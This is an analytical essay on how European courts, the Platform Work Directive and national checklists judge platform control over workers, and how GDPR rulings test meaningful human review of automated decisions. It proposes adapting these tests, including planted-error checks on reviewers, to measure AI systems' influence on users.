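One reason to count monitoring as control only when it has consequences for workers is that monitoring is so common. Hiessl observed that every platform whose status had come before the courts seemed to supervise its workers, including those that let customers define the job, so supervision alone cannot distinguish employers from other companies. Monitoring also has ordinary commercial uses, as Uber argued in France about tracking. A client may inspect a contractor's finished work without becoming an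 employer. The UK Supreme Court's comparison of Uber with hotel-booking sites is consistent with this view because it depended on how Uber used its ratings.

Under a test that includes unused powers, such as the French one, there is reason to count monitoring as control, because a company can use records it collects today to justify a penalty next month. The consequences of monitoring are also hard to prove. Riders can see that the app tracks them but usually not what the software does with the data, so a court that demands evidence of consequences favours the company, which holds that evidence. The Italian discrimination rules address a similar imbalance by requiring the company to answer the claim once the claimants have shown enough to raise a suspicion.

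Monitoring is relevant to steering power because an AI system that records what users do could later respond to it. But monitoring is poor evidence that the system is steering them now. A tester should therefore record monitoring separately, and test for consequences by varying what the user does and checking whether the system's behaviour changes.

### Four mechanisms to keep apart

The word "incentive" can conceal several ways of changing what people do. An app may combine them, but each calls for a different comparison.

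| Mechanism | Example from the cases | Comparison that would isolate its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for complying | Experience points that let a user hold more jobs | The same request with and without the reward |
| Penalty for refusing | Uber's ten-minute log-off in London | The same request with and without the penalty |
| Withheld information | A destination that the driver learns only at the pickup | The same choice with and without the information |
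| Pressure from an unknown rule | Uber's right in France to restrict access at its "reasonable discretion" | The same rule, explained to some people and not to others |

Whether something counts as a reward or a penalty depends on the baseline. If people normally book at 17:00, being able to book at 11:00 looks like a reward, but if they normally book at 11:00, having to wait until 17:00 looks like a penalty. One solution is to use a newcomer with no history as the baseline. People who refuse are penalized if they end up worse off than the newcomer, and people who comply are rewarded if they end up better off. A ranking can penalize the first group and reward the second at the same time.

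The law has not settled how much this line matters. When the Platform Work Directive was still a draft, Hiessl noted that its reach would depend on whether "restricting" workers' freedom included rewarding them for working a certain amount or at certain times. The final text also refers to "pressure". The German ruling suggests that a tester should look more closely at what people have without the reward. The levels mattered in that case because the basic work barely paid, whereas someone with a good income can easily ignore a bonus.

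A platform can influence people by withholding information, without offering a reward or imposing a penalty. A driver who cannot see a trip's destination may accept a trip they would otherwise have refused, even if refusing has no consequences. A test that looks only for rewards and penalties would miss this influence.

An unknown rule can put more pressure on people than the rule itself would justify. Deliveroo told riders in their contract that availability during booked sessions and busy periods "could" give them preference in later bookings, but gave no formula. A rider who doesn't know how much one missed session would affect later bookings may decide never to miss any. People may even obey a rule that doesn't exist, because they assume that an app that tracks them must be scoring them. A tester would also have to ask people what they expect to happen if they refuse, because inspecting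 the software would not reveal this pressure.

A company may also have considerable power without any of these mechanisms. In *The Classification of Platform Workers in Case Law* (2022), Hiessl reviewed 173 decisions from 14 countries and found courts increasingly willing to accept incentives or expectations in place of a strict duty to work. But she warned that a platform with enough workers can do without instructions, sanctions and even incentives, because someone will always take a job that another refuses. Its workers are more precarious as a result, and less likely to count as employees under the traditional tests.

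## What does the Platform Work Directive treat as control?

The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires courts to look for "facts indicating direction and control" but leaves it to each country's law to determine what those facts are. The original proposal listed them, but EU institutions dropped the list after spending more than two years rewriting it. Several countries now have their own lists or are drafting them. These checklists are the closest the law has come to a scoring rule for control, because each consists of yes-or-no questions and sets how many yes answers are enough to presume employment.

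### From five criteria to none

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, presented its proposal on 9 December 2021. It contained five criteria, and courts would have presumed employment if a platform met any two of them:

- The platform effectively determined workers' pay or set upper limits on it.
- It required workers to follow binding rules on their appearance, their conduct towards customers or the way they did the work.
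- It supervised the work or checked the quality of the results, including by electronic means.
- It effectively restricted workers' freedom to organise their work, including through sanctions. This covered the freedom to choose working hours or absences, to accept or refuse tasks, and to use subcontractors or substitutes.
- It effectively restricted workers' chances to build up a client base or work for anyone else.

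Uber's London app of 2016 would have met all five criteria, based on the British tribunal's findings. Uber capped fares, approved car models, acted on ratings, shut out drivers who refused too many trips, and kept drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details.

The Council, which represents national governments, agreed in June 2023 on a threshold of three criteria out of seven. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* explains that the Council reached seven mainly by splitting one of the Commission's criteria into three, so that limits on choosing hours, refusing tasks and using substitutes counted separately. The European Parliament wanted no criteria. Under its version, everyone who worked through a platform would have counted as an employee until the platform proved otherwise.

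The Council's rule was stricter than the Commission's for some platforms and looser for others. A platform that caps pay and supervises the work but leaves workers free in every other respect meets two criteria on either list, which is enough for the Commission's presumption of employment but not for the Council's. Another platform might fix workers' hours, penalize refusals and forbid substitutes, but let workers set their own prices and not supervise them. It meets one criterion on the Commission's list and three on the Council's, so only the Council's presumption would apply. The results differ because the lists divide nearly the same facts into criteria differently. Anyone who scores an AI system by counting indicators also has to decide how to divide them, for example whether "restricts the user's options" is one item or three.

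In December 2023, negotiators for the Council and the Parliament returned to a threshold of two criteria out of five and revised the list to include control over how tasks are allocated. National governments then refused to approve the deal. The next version replaced the list with "facts indicating control and direction" (Eunews, 2024). France voted against this version too, while Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained, which has the same effect as voting against. The other 23 governments were in favour, according to EU Reporter's *Protections for delivery riders, taxi drivers and carers*, but they did not represent the 65% of the EU's population that a Council majority also requires. Ministers agreed on a text on 11 March 2024 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

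The list was dropped because governments would not let an EU checklist determine who is an employee in their own countries. Fortune (2024) reported that the March compromise broke the deadlock by leaving the most important decisions to the member states. Platforms had also lobbied hard. According to a Euractiv report cited in ERR News' *Bolt*, the Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company Bolt once drafted a working version of the Estonian government's position.

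This was a political reason, not a finding that the list picked out the wrong platforms. According to Wolters Kluwer, most legal scholars thought the Commission's version was too rigid and did little to improve workers' protection, and they preferred the Parliament's unconditional presumption.

### How the final rule works

Under Article 5 of the European Union's Directive, a court that finds facts indicating direction and control presumes that the worker is an employee. The platform can rebut this presumption by proving that the relationship is not employment as national law defines it. According to the recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, platforms bear this burden because they have a complete overview of the relevant facts, "in particular the algorithms through which they manage their operations", while workers often cannot access these facts.

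The presumption therefore works more like a screening test than a verdict, since a platform that meets the threshold may still rebut it. The recitals add that it should not automatically lead to reclassification. It does not apply to tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a country extends it to them, and it covers only work from 2 December 2026 onwards. An outside tester of AI systems is in much the same position as the worker, because the developer holds most of the evidence. A testing scheme could copy the two steps by treating certain visible features as grounds for suspicion and then asking the developer to show that the system does not steer its users. It would need its own standard for a successful rebuttal, because labour courts take theirs from the national definition of employment.

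Under Article 4(2), the facts that guide a court include "the use of automated monitoring systems or automated decision-making systems". Article 2 defines a digital labour platform partly by its use of such systems, so every company the Directive covers has at least one. Using one is therefore not in itself a sign of control, since it cannot distinguish employers from genuine intermediaries. A court has to ask what the system does to the people who work through it.

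The Directive defines the two kinds of system by their function:

- **Automated monitoring systems** monitor, supervise or evaluate people's work by electronic means, or support someone who does.
- **Automated decision-making systems** take or support decisions that significantly affect the people doing the work. Examples include decisions on recruitment, access to tasks, earnings, working time, promotion, and the suspension or closure of an account.

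Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, so both cover simple fixed rules as well as machine-learning models. The word "support" also covers software that only recommends a decision to a manager, even though a human must make any decision to close an account.

Recital 30 widens the idea of control beyond direct orders to punitive measures and "other forms of adverse treatment or pressure". The wording of recital 8 also seems deliberate. In the version that ministers agreed in March 2024, it described algorithms taking over managers' work, including "imposing sanctions". The final version changed this to "applying adverse treatment", which is a broader category. An app that offers a rider worse shifts after a refusal is applying adverse treatment, even if the company insists that it has no penalties.

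Recital 8 also names "providing incentives" among the tasks that algorithms take over from managers, but recital 30 does not include incentives in its examples of control. The Directive thus leaves open whether rewards alone can amount to control, a question that divided German lawyers after the crowdworker ruling. Courts could treat a strong reward as "pressure". Article 12 separately forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers who are employees. The Directive does not define pressure in either place or provide a way to measure it.

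### What platforms must disclose

Courts in the Uber and Deliveroo cases worked out how the apps operated from contracts, internal documents and a bailiff's report. Article 9 of the Directive should make much of this work unnecessary. For monitoring systems, a platform must disclose what data and actions it tracks, including customers' ratings, why and how it tracks them, and who receives the data. For decision-making systems, it must disclose the categories of decision, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. It must also disclose its grounds for closing accounts, refusing payment or making similarly harmful decisions.

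Workers get a concise version of this information by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. Workers and authorities can request the detailed version, and workers' representatives receive it before the platform starts to use a system. These duties also protect people who really are self-employed, so a platform cannot avoid them by proving that its workers are not employees.

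Article 9 would require Deliveroo to tell its Italian riders which behaviour affected their priority for booking shifts, and how much it counted relative to other factors. Riders would no longer have to guess, which should ease the pressure of not knowing the rule. But a stated rule may push riders harder than a vague one if it shows that missing a single shift greatly lowers their priority.

Researchers could use the disclosures to choose which features to test, but not to measure how strongly those features affect people. For example, a platform might disclose that refusals are the most important factor in its ranking, but this would not show how many orders riders accept only because of the ranking. Platforms also have to disclose only the "main" parameters, and the information goes to workers, their representatives and authorities, not the public.

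Other provisions could supply some of the missing data. Workers have a right to the personal data that their work generates, including ratings, and can have the platform send it directly to a third party, so a group of riders could donate their records to a research project. Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate every two years how individual automated decisions affect the people who work through the platform, including their working conditions and equal treatment. A platform could comply without comparing these effects with what would have happened without the system. In a court case, the judge should be able to order the platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

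### National checklists

Leaving the facts to national law meant that lists could return there. Belgium and Portugal already had theirs when the Directive came into force.

Belgian law has eight criteria, which the Commissie Arbeidsrelaties' *Présomption pour le travail via une plateforme numérique* sets out. The first three concern whether the platform can require exclusivity, use geolocation for more than its basic service, or restrict how people carry out the work. The other five concern whether it can:

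- limit what people earn, for instance by not letting them set the price;
- impose binding rules on appearance, conduct or performance;
- monitor how people work and use the results to decide their pay, ranking or priority for future jobs;
- restrict, including through sanctions, their freedom to choose hours, refuse tasks or use substitutes;
- restrict their ability to find clients or work for others.

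Belgian courts presume employment if a platform meets three of the eight criteria or two of the last five, so the last five carry more weight. All eight concern what the platform *can* do, so the list tests for power, as the French definition of subordination does.

Some of the Belgian criteria are more precise than the Commission's. The geolocation criterion counts tracking only when it goes beyond what the basic service needs, which resembles Lord Leggatt's reasoning about Uber's ten-minute log-off. But the criterion on binding rules excludes legal requirements, especially on health and safety, whereas Lord Leggatt gave full weight to controls that Uber attributed to its licence. The Belgian approach suits a court that wants to know whether the company chose to control people, but his is better for measuring how constrained they are.

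A Belgian platform that meets the threshold can still rebut the presumption under four general criteria: the parties' intentions, the worker's freedom to organise the work, their freedom to organise their time, and the possibility of hierarchical control.

Since 2023, Portugal has required that two of six criteria be met, according to Wolters Kluwer. The six criteria cover pay, rules on how to do the work, supervision, restrictions on autonomy, disciplinary power (including deactivation), and ownership of the equipment.

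The Dutch government put a draft law out for consultation until 24 August 2026. *Draft legislative proposal for the Platform Work Act open for consultation* (Boot, 2026) lists the draft's five criteria, of which two are enough: the platform influences pay, allocates the work, supervises it, restricts the freedom to refuse tasks, or imposes binding rules on appearance, conduct or performance. The criteria are in the explanatory memorandum, while the presumption refers only to indications of direction and supervision.

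The longest list is in Luxembourg's *Proposition de loi portant modification du Code du travail* (Chambre des Députés, 2026), which has 13 criteria. Seven correspond to the Council's seven of 2023. The other six are that the platform markets the service, sets the conditions for access to jobs, receives the customer's payment, ranks workers, handles communication with the customer, and can exclude a worker. Meeting one criterion creates a presumption of employment that the platform can rebut, and meeting three establishes employment conclusively.

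That conclusive rule fits awkwardly with the Directive, which calls for a "rebuttable" presumption but also lets countries give workers more protection than it requires. The Chambre des salariés (2026), which represents Luxembourg's employees, welcomed the bill's fairly open wording because it could cover many kinds of platform work. The bill may never become law. Marc Baum, a member of parliament, introduced it on his own initiative, and the Chambre de Commerce (2026) refused to endorse it because the government was already preparing legislation with employers and unions.

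Estonia's draft law came with examples of control but apparently didn't specify how many must be present for employment to be presumed. A ministry adviser told ERR News that the presumption might apply if, for example, workers have no say over their pay, or if the platform assigns jobs, monitors the work or penalizes workers. Bolt expected the draft to change almost nothing, because existing Estonian law does not presume employment where people freely choose the time, place and manner of their work. Wolt, a delivery company, however, objected that one provision seemed to presume employment for *all* paid platform work, according to ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*.

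An imaginary delivery app shows how much the choice of list matters. The app selects a rider for each order, sets the pay, tracks the delivery and collects the customer's money. It has no power to use the tracking for anything else or to impose rules on conduct. Riders can choose their hours, refuse orders, send substitutes and work for competitors.

| Rule | Threshold | Criteria the app meets | Result |
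|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | 2 of 5 | Pay, supervision | Presumption |
| Council position, 2023 | 3 of 7 | Pay, supervision | No presumption |
| Belgium, in force | 3 of 8, or 2 of the last 5 | Pay | No presumption |
| Portugal, in force | 2 of 6 | Pay, supervision | Presumption |
| Netherlands, government draft | 2 of 5 | Pay, supervision, allocation | Presumption |
| Luxembourg, Baum's bill | 1 of 13, or 3 of 13 for a conclusive finding | At least pay, supervision, customer's payment | Employment, with no rebuttal |
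| Estonia, draft | No number | Pay, supervision, allocation | Unclear |

The app has the same power over its riders in every row, but the results differ because legislators chose different lists and thresholds. Nobody has yet worked out how often each rule would give the wrong result.

Wolters Kluwer raises a more basic objection to lists of this kind. Legislators normally create a presumption when something is hard to prove, so that a person can prove an easier fact instead. But in most cases, a rider who can prove that a platform sets the pay, punishes refusals and forbids substitutes has already proved employment, so the presumption adds little. Wolters Kluwer suggests using weaker indicators, requiring fewer of them, or dropping the conditions altogether.

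Luxembourg's bill relies on facts that are easy to observe, such as whether an app collects the customer's payment. Such facts are weak evidence of control, since a marketplace might collect payments only to prevent fraud. This may be acceptable in a law that shifts the burden of proof, because the platform normally gets a chance to explain. But an evaluation that only added up easy indicators could give a high score to a system that doesn't steer anyone.

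Some countries have presumptions that do not concern control. Existing Dutch law presumes an employment contract when someone has worked for another party for three months in a row, either every week or for at least 20 hours a month. Greece presumes that platform workers are *self-employed* if their contracts grant them certain freedoms. Wolters Kluwer considers the Greek rule incompatible with the Directive because it can only help the platform.

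### Which countries have acted

Four countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász (2026) lists them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, citing a survey by the news site EUobserver. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted all of these except Lithuania. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had complied with parts of the Directive.

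Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had pressed the government for one and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support this as a way to end subcontracted labour. Subcontracting exposes a gap in any test of control, because a court that finds riders are employees may still have to decide whether the app's owner or an intermediary employs them.

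An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so drivers in most of the EU cannot yet use the new presumption against a platform unless their country already had its own. Governments that implement the Directive late risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws while implementing the Directive, although the Directive forbids using it as a reason to reduce protection. The Commission must review the Directive by 2 December 2029 and pay particular attention to whether the presumption is effective.

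Outside the EU, the ILO's treaty of June 2026 also makes the facts the main guide to employment status. The ILO's drafts for the negotiations dealt with automated systems separately. They would have required platforms to tell workers about systems that monitor or evaluate them, and given workers human review of certain automated decisions. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify the treaty as a minimum standard for gig workers worldwide.

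## When does a machine's recommendation count as the decision?

Employment law concerns how far a platform controls its workers, while European data protection law raises a related question about the people who supervise the platform's software. If the software recommends closing a driver's account and an employee approves, did the employee make the decision or only confirm the software's decision? To answer, courts and regulators have to judge how much the software influences a person, usually the company's own reviewer rather than the driver.

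### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and challenge the result.

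Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company cannot avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes joint guidelines in which European data protection authorities rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch draft adds that if reviewers have no room to judge whether other information matters, the decision may still count as solely automated.

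### The SCHUFA ruling

According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the first case on Article 22 to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that made no final decisions on loans. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use these scores when they decide whether to lend. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

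The court disagreed on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

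The ruling made the outcome depend on how much the lender relied on the score, not on who formally refused the loan. A supplier of AI recommendations could therefore be responsible for a decision that its customer's staff sign. But the court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is imperfect evidence of reliance. A bank that checked every applicant's income and debts itself might refuse nearly the same people without seeing a score. A tester could measure reliance by giving loan officers the same application with a good score and with a bad one, and seeing how often their decision changed.

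### The Amsterdam deactivation case

Eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's human reviewers played a meaningful part in its decisions to permanently deactivate four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and a specialised team then investigated each case under internal protocols. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the lower court had accepted this description as proof of meaningful human intervention.

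On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. Uber also had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The court concluded that their work was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers' case, quotes this passage in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the reviewers spoke to a driver after a temporary block before making a final decision.

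The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The two courts differed mainly in the evidence they required. The lower court accepted Uber's account of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted to know what the procedure had achieved, much as labour courts judge by the facts rather than the contract. Requiring two reviewers to agree adds little if both trust the software, because they will always agree. An interview is better evidence because it can bring in facts that the software lacks, but an employee could still listen to a driver and then follow the software. The share of flagged drivers whom the team cleared would have been more direct evidence.

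In a related ruling on the same day, the court found that Uber's automated pricing also affected drivers considerably. A single fare might matter little, but the system set the price of every ride, and together those prices determined what a driver earned. Testing an AI system only one recommendation at a time could miss influence that builds up in the same way.

However, the court interpreted the right to an explanation as covering only fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) objected in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that people also need an explanation when a human formally makes the decision but an algorithm may have been crucial to it. SCHUFA has since reduced this problem where the human relies strongly on a score. But Article 22 still sorts decisions into two classes, whereas a recommendation can influence a reviewer to any degree.

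### The 2026 fine

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The regulator says Uber has since stopped the violations.

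This case was easier than the one in Amsterdam because the regulator did not have to judge the quality of any human review. It found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation.

Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and according to the EDPB's summary of 8 October 2026, no court had yet made a final decision.

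The size of the fine is a poor measure of how strongly the software influenced anyone. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for such violations, and this fine was about 1.85% of Uber's, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, the rule behind the fine, to list the conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could make a decision by automated means alone even where a human could have made it.

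### Human decisions under the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive is stricter than Article 22 for people who work through apps. Under its Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. There is no exception for contracts or consent. The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its automated systems. They must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalize them for doing it.

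Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of decisions that automated systems take *or support*, which largely answers Metikoš's objection for these workers. The platform must give workers written reasons when it suspends or closes their account, and it must reply within two weeks if they ask for a review.

Protection from dismissal matters because a right to override does little for someone who is afraid to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories from 2014 to 2019. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In such an office, the software's recommendation has the force of a manager's instruction. A tester could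 therefore examine the reviewers using the same indicators that labour courts use for platform workers, such as sanctions and restricted choice.

The Directive does not define when a human has "taken" a decision. Reviewers with competence, authority and protection can disagree with the software, but they may still approve every recommendation. Courts will probably need the kind of evidence that was missing in Amsterdam.

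### What a tester could measure

Regulators have started to suggest what organisations should record. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists how often reviewers override the system, how many errors they detect, how quickly they react and how often they agree with each other. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, and it sets no pass marks. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to set their own target accuracy rates and tolerances, according to its *Human review*.

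Review time is the easiest of these to record. A reviewer who approves a 20-page file in six seconds has not read it. But a slow reviewer may just be tired or distracted, and different decisions need different amounts of time. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence.

A tester should also check what information reviewers can see. The Dutch draft describes an algorithm that marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, when the employee had been at the dentist. A reviewer who can look up the appointment may correct the mistake, but even a conscientious reviewer has almost no basis for disagreeing if they see only the clock-in times and the algorithm's rating.

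The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers overturn, is an ambiguous measure of their independence. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the software is rarely wrong. A high rate may mean that the software is faulty. The EDPS checklist warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is not fit for use.

### Why a 2% override rate can mean two things

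Suppose two offices each review 1,000 recommendations to close drivers' accounts and overturn 20 of them. In Office A, the software is good and the reviewers are careful. In Office B, the software is wrong ten times as often, and the reviewers choose which cases to overturn more or less at random, to appear to be working.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
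| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 18 (90%) | 4 (2%) |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 2 (0.2%) | 16 (2%) |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Drivers who wrongly lose their accounts | 2 | 196 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 45 | 1 |

Outsiders who saw only the override rate could not tell the offices apart. They would not know which recommendations were wrong, since finding that out is the reviewers' job.

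A tester can solve this problem by adding 50 invented cases to each office's queue, each with a recommendation that the file contradicts. For instance, the software might flag a driver for taking a detour to inflate the fare when the file shows that the direct road was closed that day. Because the tester knows that all 50 recommendations are wrong, the share that reviewers catch shows how well they detect errors. If reviewers caught planted errors at the same rates as real ones, Office A would catch about 45 and Office B about one.

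The arithmetic shows what else a tester needs. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of correct ones that they overturn. The override rate *r* is then:

*r* = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A single observed number cannot settle three unknowns. Planted errors provide an estimate of *h*. To estimate *f*, the tester can add cases in which the recommendation is known to be correct, which also exposes reviewers who catch every error by rejecting everything. The software's real error rate then follows:

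*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

For Office A this gives about 2%, which is right. For Office B it gives zero divided by zero. The reviewers there overturn correct and wrong recommendations equally often, so their overrides contain no information about how good the software is.

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers who catch an amount with a misplaced comma may still miss a plausible accusation based on incomplete data. Planting errors can also change the behavior being measured. The EDPS recommends them partly to keep reviewers alert, so a reviewer who expects them may be more careful than usual. The tester also has to remove the invented cases before anyone acts on them.

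Planted errors show whether people correct the software, which is not quite the same as how much it influences them. Suppose Office B's reviewers wrongly close 49 of the 50 invented accounts. If they would close only five when given the same files without a recommendation, the software changed 44 decisions. If they would close 49 anyway, they are bad at the job, but the software did not influence them. A tester therefore needs a second group of reviewers who see the same cases without the recommendation. The EDPS checklist includes a version of this comparison, with periodic tests of how operators decide without the system.

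### Do reviewers follow bad advice?

Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, made such a comparison in an experiment with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. EDPS summarises the experiment. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system and others decided without them. Of the two systems used, only one was designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, so their oversight did not filter out the bias. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. This resembles Office B, where reviewers are as likely to accept a bad recommendation as a good one, but the cause may be loyalty to the employer as much as trust in the machine.

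An earlier experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, comes closer to a test with planted errors. In it, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions, some of which were wrong. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were also susceptible. These were specialists judging images in their own field, while most people who ask an AI system for advice are not specialists in the subject they ask about.

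Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch wrong recommendations. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. A company that gives its reviewers the software's reasons has therefore not shown that they can tell when those reasons are bad.

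## How consistently do the legal tests work?

The courts' reliability is easier to check than their accuracy. A tester who plants errors in a reviewer's queue can score the reviewer's accuracy, but there is no known right answer to whether a rider is an employee. Reliability means reaching the same result when judging the same thing again, and European courts have judged the same few platforms hundreds of times. If judges who spend months on one app cannot agree on how much it controls people, a tester who applies their indicators to a chatbot has little reason to expect more consistent results.

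### About 600 European decisions

The main evidence is Hiessl's collection of European rulings on the status of platform workers. It contained about 220 decisions in June 2022, according to *The legal status of platform workers* (Hießl, 2022; she publishes under both spellings). It had passed 320 by that autumn and reached about 600 by late 2023, according to her slides, *Platform work & algorithmic management*. An updated version, published in Portuguese in *Trabalho em plataformas* (Hiessl, Gonsales and colleagues, 2024), covers 18 countries.

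Almost nine in ten of the 320 decisions concerned delivery or ride-hailing, and roughly 70% of the 600 were court rulings from France or Spain. The collection is therefore good evidence of how courts treat riders and drivers, but weak evidence for cleaners or people who work online.

Workers usually won. By June 2022, courts and authorities had found subordination in more than three quarters of cases, counting only the highest ruling so far in each. When an appeal changed the result, it was much more likely to reclassify a self-employed person as an employee than the reverse. Almost every ruling by a court of last instance favoured employment or a similar status, such as the "worker" status of Uber drivers in Britain.

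Hießl found conflicting decisions in virtually every country with more than one decision. Differences between national laws cannot explain these conflicts. Some of the conflicts are only apparent, because the authorities were answering different questions. The Swedish and Norwegian cases, for example, concerned only health and safety duties. Someone can also be an employee for tax purposes without having an employee's rights under labour law. Other conflicts may reflect differences between platforms or between versions of the same app.

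Agreement can also arise by chance. If two courts ignored the facts and each independently ruled for the worker with 75% probability, they would agree in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). A high share of rulings for workers shows which way courts lean, but not whether they can distinguish platforms that control workers from those that do not.

Courts also do not judge independently of each other. Belgian, Swiss and Italian courts have cited France's Cour de cassation, and Swiss and Irish courts have cited the UK Supreme Court. This makes the law more uniform, but it makes agreement between courts weaker evidence that the tests work consistently, because courts that consult each other's rulings will agree more often than courts that decide alone.

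### Agreed facts, different weights

The rulings conflicted mostly because judges disagreed about how much each feature of the contract should count, and sometimes about whether it should count at all. Hiessl found that in the overwhelming majority of decisions, the two sides agreed on all the major features that the court considered relevant. A platform imposes the same terms on thousands of people, so there is usually plenty of proof of what those terms are.

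Courts disagree most clearly about the right to send a substitute. Of the eight countries with rulings on food-delivery riders by September 2021, the United Kingdom was the only one whose courts treated a substitution clause as ruling out an employment relationship, according to Hießl. Courts elsewhere discounted the right where using it seemed impractical. One Dutch court discounted it even though riders did use substitutes, because they could not build a business that way.

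Courts also split over binding rules on matters such as riders' conduct towards customers. Some excused the rules because a platform has a reasonable interest in guaranteeing its customers a certain standard. Others reasoned that a company cannot lawfully use self-employed people to sell a highly standardised service.

Decisions also differ on partial limits on working for others. Platforms commonly forbid workers to serve other customers while logged in, or to exchange contact details with customers they meet through the app. Swedish decisions dismissed such limits as reasonably necessary for the business, while the Cour de cassation treated Uber's as comparable to an exclusivity clause.

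Pay was the indicator that courts used most consistently, and almost all of them considered whether the platform set or capped it. In the few cases about household services, workers could often set their own fees, and this freedom was regularly a key factor. Danish and Swedish authorities found these workers self-employed, and a Norwegian court treated them as employees of the households they cleaned. Only the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that such a platform, the cleaning service Helpling, was an employer. Most chatbots do not pay their users, so pay has no obvious counterpart in measuring AI influence, which is a problem for the proposal.

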